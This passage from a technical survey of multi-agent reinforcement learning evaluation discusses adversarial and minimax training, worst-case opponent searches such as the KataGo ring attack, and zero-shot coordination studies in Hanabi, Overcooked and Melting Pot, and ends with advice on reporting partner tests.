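| Against gradient attacks | 98.0% | 96.5% | 41.7% | 10.4% | 21.9% |
| Against Wolfpack attacks | 96.5% | 92.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% | 25.4% |
| Against coordination attacks | 99.3% | 95.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |

Each defence does best against the attack it trained on, but training against coordination attacks also carries over well to the other two. The last column is encouraging because none of these teams trained with a missing unit. But when all the team's units started with 20% less health, the win rate was only 20%, compared with 0% for plain QMIX.

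Lee, Kang and colleagues tested the teams on attacks generated with new random seeds, but only on known kinds of attack. In Go, defences that worked against known attacks failed when researchers ran a new search against the finished program, so a similar search would be a useful test of these teams.

The results also don't show how these teams would do against a smarter enemy army. An enemy in StarCraft can't blank an agent's observations or take over its units, though a faulty sensor or a hacked controller might do so in a real robot team. The neutral-unit attack works only if the attacker can add units to the battle. The robot and Go adversaries needed only the moves that any player can make, although the Go adversary could also query KataGo's network.

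### Minimax training

A team can also prepare for the worst during training. M3DDPG, a 2019 extension of MADDPG, does this by having each agent learn as if all the others were about to act against it. Its aim for agent i is to

maximise over πᵢ the minimum over a₋ᵢ of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where πᵢ chooses the agent's own action aᵢ, a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, and Qᵢ is the critic's estimate of the agent's return. Ordinary MADDPG uses the actions that the others' current policies choose instead of the worst ones.

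Finding the exact minimum at every update would take too long. M3DDPG therefore treats the critic's estimate as a straight line close to the others' current actions, and moves each action a small step in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest:

aⱼ′ = aⱼ − α∇ⱼQᵢ

Here ∇ⱼQᵢ measures how the estimate changes with agent j's action, and α sets the size of the step. This takes little more computation than ordinary training, but it tests only actions near the current ones. Suppose a predator's estimated return is 6 if the prey keeps turning at the same rate, 5.8 if it turns slightly more sharply, and 0 if it doubles back. M3DDPG will train the predator against the sharper turn and may never train it against doubling back.

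Larger steps would cover more possibilities but can make agents too cautious, especially if the method treats partners as adversaries. A guard whose partner always goes to the wrong exit scores 0 whatever it does. All its policies then have the same worst case, so minimax training doesn't favor any of them. In the version of simple tag where a predator loses a point for touching the prey alone, a predator that expects its teammates to abandon it does best by never touching the prey.

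Preparing for the worst opponent can also reduce performance against other opponents. The guards with the shared coin, for example, score less against a prey that usually goes left than they would by playing "both left". Excessive caution may also be one reason M3DDPG and its successor M3PPO did worse than ordinary MAPPO against held-out enemies in Kim and colleagues' StarCraft tests.

Lee, Kang and colleagues try to avoid this by increasing the difficulty gradually. They raise the maximum probability of an action attack in steps of 10%, and only while the team succeeds at least 80% of the time. They also limit how many agents are attacked. On 2s3z, a limit of one agent worked best and attacks on larger groups made it harder to learn a robust policy, while 8m teams could cope with attacks on up to four agents.

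### Are worst-case opponents realistic?

A search gives the adversary thousands of games against an agent that never changes. Few real opponents get that much practice, and many have aims other than making the agent fail. If predators will mostly meet ordinary prey, their average score against ordinary prey is a reasonable measure of success, and protecting them against one unlikely opponent could lower that score. The drop can be large, as it was for the StarCraft team whose normal win rate fell to 35% after retraining.

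A search can also find a worst case that is uninformative. In simple tag without the penalty for leaving the play area, for example, the search would show only that the prey is faster than the predators. Researchers therefore have to decide which opponents are allowed before they can interpret the result.

KataGo is the best argument for searching anyway. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its flaws before their attack. Once the ring attack was known, a human could use it to win, so it was a realistic failure that years of ordinary play had not revealed. Adding the original adversary to a fixed test set would have helped only briefly, because the patched network beat that adversary but lost nearly half its games to a retrained version.

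A frozen victim is also often realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further learning can't introduce new faults. Anyone with a copy can then practise against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a system that keeps updating while adversaries look for weaknesses might be harder to attack.

On small benchmarks, a search needs little enough computation that researchers can run it alongside fixed tests. Training one prey against each of the 45 predator teams in the main EPyMARL comparison, for 625,000 steps each, would take about four hours of simulation on a personal computer, plus the time for the networks' calculations. Researchers could then test each new prey against the other teams. A prey has probably found a weakness in the team it trained against if it escapes only that team. If it escapes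 every team, it may just be very good at dodging.

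## Frozen partners and cooperation with strangers

The tests so far change only the opponent, so when three predators chase a new prey, each still has the two teammates it trained with. A converted task trains the whole team together, so each predator can come to rely on its teammates' habits, which stay the same when the prey changes. A team that catches every prey may still fail when a stranger replaces one of its members. In the small prediction game of Tessera and colleagues, scores fell by about half when strangers replaced two of the four agents.

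### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Researchers study cooperation with strangers under two names. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates it has never met, like a robot that joins an existing football team. The newcomer can watch its teammates during the game and adjust to them. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, define the goal as finding the policy π that

maximises the average of V(τ, π) over teammates τ drawn from a test set,

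where V is the team's expected return. The designer doesn't know the test set but may assume that everyone in it is competent, meaning that the team could reach some minimum return if the right partner joined.

In zero-shot coordination, separate designers each train an agent, and the agents then play together without having practiced together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from different firms that meet in traffic. The designers may agree beforehand on a learning algorithm but not on how their agents will behave in the game. The partner is again a stranger, but its designer used the same algorithm to prepare it for strangers. An algorithm that solves this problem may therefore produce agents that play badly with people. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

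### Private conventions in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is a popular test because players have to make sense of each other's hints. The players share one score and build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Everyone can see the other players' cards but not their own. A player can play a card, discard one, or give one of a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all the blue cards in a partner's hand. The game ends early if the team plays three cards out of order.

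Agents that train together can give a hint a second meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), "blue" means "play your leftmost card". Each hint then conveys more, but only to a partner that knows the code. Hu and colleagues found two agents, trained separately with the same algorithm, that read a hint of the fifth colour differently. For one it meant "discard your first card", and for the other it meant "play your second card". Self-play does nothing to discourage such codes, because the agent's partner is always a copy that uses the same one.

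Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes many of these codes useless by relabelling the game. Swapping blue and red everywhere leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, so they shuffle the colours separately for each player at the start of every training game. When one player hints "blue", its partner may see "red". A code that depends on one particular colour then fails, while a hint that shows which cards have the same colour still works. Formally, the method looks for the joint policy π that

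maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all relabellings φ,

where J is the expected return and π¹ and π² are the two players' policies.

A game with ten levers shows how this changes an agent's choice. Two players each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents train together, so they can settle on one of the nine and score 1 with each other. With a stranger who has also settled on one of the nine, they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-Play agents can't tell the nine apart, so they choose the tenth and score 0.9 with each other.

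Hu and colleagues then tested Other-Play in two-player Hanabi. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design, and paired every agent with every other agent from the same method. In the resulting square table of scores, the diagonal holds each agent's score with its own copy, and the cross-play score is the average of the other cells. The basic method, SAD, was the leading learning algorithm for Hanabi at the time. The auxiliary task trains an agent to predict whether a card is safe to play or discard. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

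| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent | Worst agent's average with the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 | about 0 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 | about 0.5 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 | about 0.5 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 | about 20 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so they don't predict the differences in cross-play. The bottom two rows are 4.4 points apart in cross-play, but only 1.4 without their worst agents. Most of the gain from adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task therefore comes from avoiding one agent that could hardly play with anyone else. With 12 agents per method, avoiding such an agent may partly be luck.

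Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and the Other-Play team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks. Yet the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Cross-play is an easy way to expose agents that can cooperate only with themselves, but a high score evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

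*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern in three-player Hanabi. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with Clone Bot, which imitates human players. Off-belief learning builds agents in levels, and first-level agents use no conventions. Agents at every level scored higher with Clone Bot than the Other-Play agents did.

### A frozen model of a human player

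An obvious way to prepare an agent to work with people is to train it with a partner that imitates a person. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this in a simple version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns 20 points. The game has five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collide and one where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

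The procedure had three steps:

1. They recorded pairs of people playing, 12 to 17 games per kitchen, and split the recordings into two halves.
2. They trained one network on each half to predict a person's next action, a technique called behaviour cloning. One network became the training partner, and they kept the other, the "proxy human", for testing.
3. They trained an agent with PPO, first in self-play and then increasingly with the frozen human model.

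Agents trained through self-play or in a population did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy human. Agents trained with the human model did much better with the proxy, though not as well as agents trained with the proxy itself. With real people the difference was smaller. Sixty users each played all five kitchens with one agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

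The replays suggest what went wrong for the self-play agents. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only the top one and waited for its soup while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The human model acts more erratically than a self-play partner, so the agent may benefit simply from seeing a wider variety of situations, whether or not they resemble human play. They thought this unlikely, but the next experiment makes it more plausible.

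### A pool of frozen partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents for Overcooked with a varied pool of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds, and save each agent before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 frozen partners.
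2. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from those 96.

Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, such as which side to pass on, and the early versions are clumsy. The new agent has to adapt to all of them, because the frozen partners can't adapt to it.

Strouse and colleagues tested the agents with three kinds of held-out partner: a human proxy like Carroll's, self-play agents with new seeds and various network designs, and untrained agents. The table shows average deliveries per game across five kitchens.

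| Training pool | Human proxy | New self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions of each partner | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three versions, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Final versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Final versions only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier versions more than halves the number of deliveries with the human proxy. Part of this drop may be because the pool shrinks from 96 partners to 32, but varying the networks recovers some of the loss without adding partners. The last column is the least surprising, since the full pool already contains untrained agents.

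Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to an agent trained with a frozen human model. Variety among training partners evidently helps even when none of it comes from people. But the human model was probably not very good, because it was trained on half the data from only five recorded games per kitchen, so the comparison doesn't show that human data are useless.

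A larger pool doesn't help if all its members share a blind spot. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra steps there, so every self-play partner learns to cook onion soup, and adding partners trained from new seeds wouldn't change that. A person who dislikes onions may still want to cook tomato soup, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent then gets in the way.

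*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses a generative model of players to produce varied partners. The method first trains the model on simulated players and can then fine-tune it on a small amount of human data, so that the partners behave more like people.

### Partners that expose a weakness

Wang, Rahman and colleagues build the pool around whatever the learner is currently bad at. They measure this by cooperative regret:

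regret = best score any partner could get with this teammate − learner's score with this teammate

If an ideal partner would score 10 with a teammate and the learner scores 4, the regret is 6. If the teammate never does anything useful, no partner can score, so the regret is 0. Searching for teammates with high regret therefore favours those with whom the learner could do better, whereas searching for low scores would turn up plenty of useless teammates.

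Their method, ROTATE, repeats two steps:

1. Freeze the learner and train a new teammate to have high regret, together with an ideal partner for that teammate.
2. Freeze the new teammate, add it to the pool, and train the learner with teammates drawn from the whole pool with equal chances.

High regret can still come from sabotage. For example, a robot cook might work well with its ideal partner but stop for the rest of the game if anyone else comes too close. The learner then scores nothing and has little to learn from. ROTATE therefore also rewards a teammate if an ideal partner could take over from the learner partway through the game and still score well.

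The researchers checked this in a small game with a sabotage move that ends play immediately. Teammates trained only for high regret over a whole game chose sabotage almost every time in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

The main test covered five Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game, with 9 to 13 held-out teammates per task. Some were independent PPO agents with various seeds and rewards, some came from BRDiv, an earlier method for creating diverse partners, and some followed hand-written rules. Wang, Rahman and colleagues divided each score by an estimate of the best possible score with that teammate, so that the learner isn't penalized simply for having a weak teammate. ROTATE had a higher average than Fictitious Co-Play and the other methods on five of the six tasks.

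It lost in a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to make soup alone. Minimax Return won there. It trains the learner with teammates that try to keep the team's score low, which gives the learner good reason to work alone, and working alone works well in this kitchen. The same method did worst in the foraging game and in the kitchen where the cooks depend on each other. A high score with strangers is therefore not enough to show that an agent has learned to cooperate, because it may have learned to ignore its teammates.

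Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with the held-out PPO agents, probably because they resemble the self-play agents in its own pool. The gap between the two methods would presumably have been smaller if all the test partners had been PPO agents.

### When a stranger makes no difference

Some agents seem to cope with unfamiliar partners without special training. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (December 2025), LeRoy and Kolb reported this for independent PPO in a game where two observers and two drones pursue moving targets. Only drones can catch a target. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too, even if it is beyond their own range.

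They compared independent PPO with their own method, which switches each agent at random between three learning algorithms during training so that its teammates get used to different partners. They also tested PPO with one shared network for the drones and another for the observers. To test cooperation with a stranger, they replaced a randomly chosen team member in each game with an agent trained with double DQN, an algorithm not used in the team's training. The ± figures are standard deviations.

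| Training | Score with training partners | Score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating partners | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |
| PPO with shared networks | −4 ± 25 | 6 ± 36 |

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that independent PPO learned the game and not just its partners' habits. They suggest that teammates who keep changing during training prevent private conventions from forming. That can't be the whole explanation, because self-play agents in Hanabi and Overcooked developed conventions even though their partners kept changing too. The bottom row doesn't help settle this, since those teams failed even with their training partners.

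The task offers a simpler explanation. An observer helps the drones just by flying near a target, because the game passes on the information automatically. Observers and drones don't need a shared code, so almost any observer that finds targets should be useful to almost any drone that chases them. In Hanabi, by contrast, a player has to work out what its partner meant by a hint. The test was also fairly mild, because three of the four agents in each game had trained together.

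The scores vary so much that a real loss could easily go unnoticed. With 100 games in each condition, the difference between 125 and 129 would have a margin of error of about 41 points, a third of the average score. A useful check would be to replace an observer with one that never moves. If the drones still scored about 125, the game would hardly test cooperation.

### Melting Pot

In Fictitious Co-Play and ROTATE, frozen partners are part of the training. Melting Pot, a collection of test games from DeepMind, uses them only for testing. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced its vocabulary:

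- The substrate is the game world, including the map, the objects and the rules.
- The focal population is the group of agents under test.
- The background population is a group of frozen bots that the focal agents have never met.
- A scenario is a substrate combined with a background population.

Researchers can train their agents on a substrate however they like, except with the bots. Like a frozen prey, the bots become part of the game the focal agents face. Unlike a converted task, this game is often not fully cooperative, because the focal agents may have separate rewards.

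Focal agents outnumber the bots in resident mode; in visitor mode, the bots are the majority. One visitor scenario puts four agents that prefer red berries among twelve bots that plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when most are the same colour, so the visitors do best to go along with green. A third mode, universalisation, fills every place with copies of one focal agent to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

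The designers usually make a bot by training it with a reward for a specific behaviour, and they can combine several behaviours with simple rules. In the game Clean Up, for example, players earn points by picking berries, which grow poorly if nobody cleans the river. One bot cleans only when other players are cleaning.

The main score is the average return of the focal agents, rescaled for each scenario:

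score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest return often comes from an agent that acts at random, and the highest from an "exploiter" that trained directly on the scenario.

Leibo and colleagues tested three algorithms on 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. They also trained "prosocial" versions, in which the agents share their rewards, as they do in a fully cooperative task. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In a game based on the stag hunt, where cooperating is risky if others don't, the prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well as the ordinary versions in training, but closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, and less cooperative bots took advantage of them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

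*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The simplest of the three algorithms moved from last place to first. The researchers think this is mainly because they had added a component that rescales rewards, which one of its rivals already had. Such details can evidently matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

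The rescaled scores can also mislead. In the game Coins, the random agent's return is a large negative number, which pushes up the other agents' rescaled scores. If the random agent scored −100 and the best agent 5, for example, an agent that scored 0 would get 0.95 out of 1. Agapiou and colleagues looked at how the agents played and found that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of competent bots while the others interfered with them.

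### The Melting Pot contest

A 2023 NeurIPS contest showed how hard it is to measure cooperation with a single number. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of its 23 teams, whose final entries played 51 held-out scenarios. They estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from its scores and a list of the abilities each scenario requires. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. The winner used hand-written rules for specific substrates.

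Entrants evidently tailored their agents to the substrates, which they knew, even though the scenarios were secret. The score also excludes the bots' returns, so an agent that strips the berry bushes may score well while leaving less for everyone else. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* therefore compares the focal agents' returns with the bots' for the top 12 teams, and recommends looking at more than the focal average.

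The follow-up contest in 2024 applied the same idea to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the test, which uses a natural-language simulation to measure how well an agent finds opportunities for mutual gain with different partners in different situations.

### Partners that adapt in return

A frozen partner can react during a game, like the bot in Clean Up, but unlike a person, it can't get better at working with a particular agent from one game to the next. Carroll and colleagues found that people learned to predict the self-play agents' routes and got out of their way. The researchers suspect this is partly why the advantage of training with a human model was smaller with real people than with the proxy. If so, a frozen proxy makes inflexible agents look like worse partners than they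 are for people.

Testing with frozen partners can also make flexible agents look better than they are. Suppose a robot trains with frozen partners that each keep to one side of a corridor. It learns to step to the other side whenever someone blocks its way, and this works with every partner in the pool. But when two such robots meet, they can both step aside at the same moment and block each other again. A test with the frozen partners would miss this problem, though Melting Pot's universalisation mode could reveal it.

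Carroll and colleagues point out that their agent couldn't learn to take advantage of human adaptation because it trained with a frozen human model. Researchers could at least test for this by freezing the agent and letting a new partner learn alongside it for, say, 100 games. The score in the first game would measure how well the agent deals with a stranger, and the improvement after that would measure how easily a partner can learn to work with the agent.

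### What to report about partner tests

Researchers should first report how they made the test partners, including the algorithm, rewards and any hand-written rules, and how similar those partners are to the training partners. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether an agent, such as one trained with Fictitious Co-Play, did well because it can adapt to new partners or because it trained with similar ones.

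The number of partners is a poor measure of their variety, as the pool of onion cooks shows. A better check is to have the test partners play each other. If two partners get the same scores with everyone, the second adds little to the test. Wang, Rahman and colleagues used this kind of cross-play to remove redundant teammates from their test sets.

Variety can also come from the software. Researchers usually run cross-play between agents trained with the same code but different seeds, although zero-shot coordination is supposed to work between teams that write their own programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by creating 22 variants of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative game that others proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The variants differed in details such as the type of network and how the learning rate changed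 over time. The researchers dropped half of them because their agents played badly even with copies of themselves.

For the other 11 variants, the average score was 4.89 between agents from the same variant and 4.85 between agents from different ones. At least for this algorithm and game, partners that differed only in seed were therefore about as hard a test as partners that also differed in code. But one group made all the variants, and variants from independent teams might differ more. The result also doesn't cover partners trained with a different algorithm or human partners.

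The full cross-play table is more informative than its average. Two groups of agents could each have a convention that works perfectly within the group but scores nothing with the other group, and the average would look the same as if all the agents cooperated moderately well. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a test needs enough seeds to find all the clusters.

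In one of Wolski and colleagues' variants, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. If all eight play each other, 18 of the 28 pairs contain at least one of these three, so the 28 results aren't independent. A confidence interval that treats them as independent will usually be too narrow. Wolski and colleagues avoid this by using each agent in only one pair per variant when they estimate the uncertainty.

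Besides the average, researchers should report an agent's score with its worst partner, as a share of what an ideal agent would score with that partner. In Hanabi, the agents with the auxiliary task averaged a respectable 17.65 in cross-play, but one of them scored almost nothing with the others. Anyone deploying a single agent needs to know about that risk. The score with an idle or random partner is also useful, because it shows how much the agent could have achieved alone.

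A partner test would take little compute in simple tag. With five training runs of one algorithm, there are 60 ways to fill the three predators' places with predators from three different runs. Simulating 100 episodes takes 1.2 seconds, so running each of the 60 mixed teams for 100 episodes against the same frozen prey would take 72 seconds per algorithm, or about 11 minutes for all nine algorithms in the EPyMARL benchmark. Since the prey would stay the same, any drop in performance compared with the original teams would come from the change of partners.
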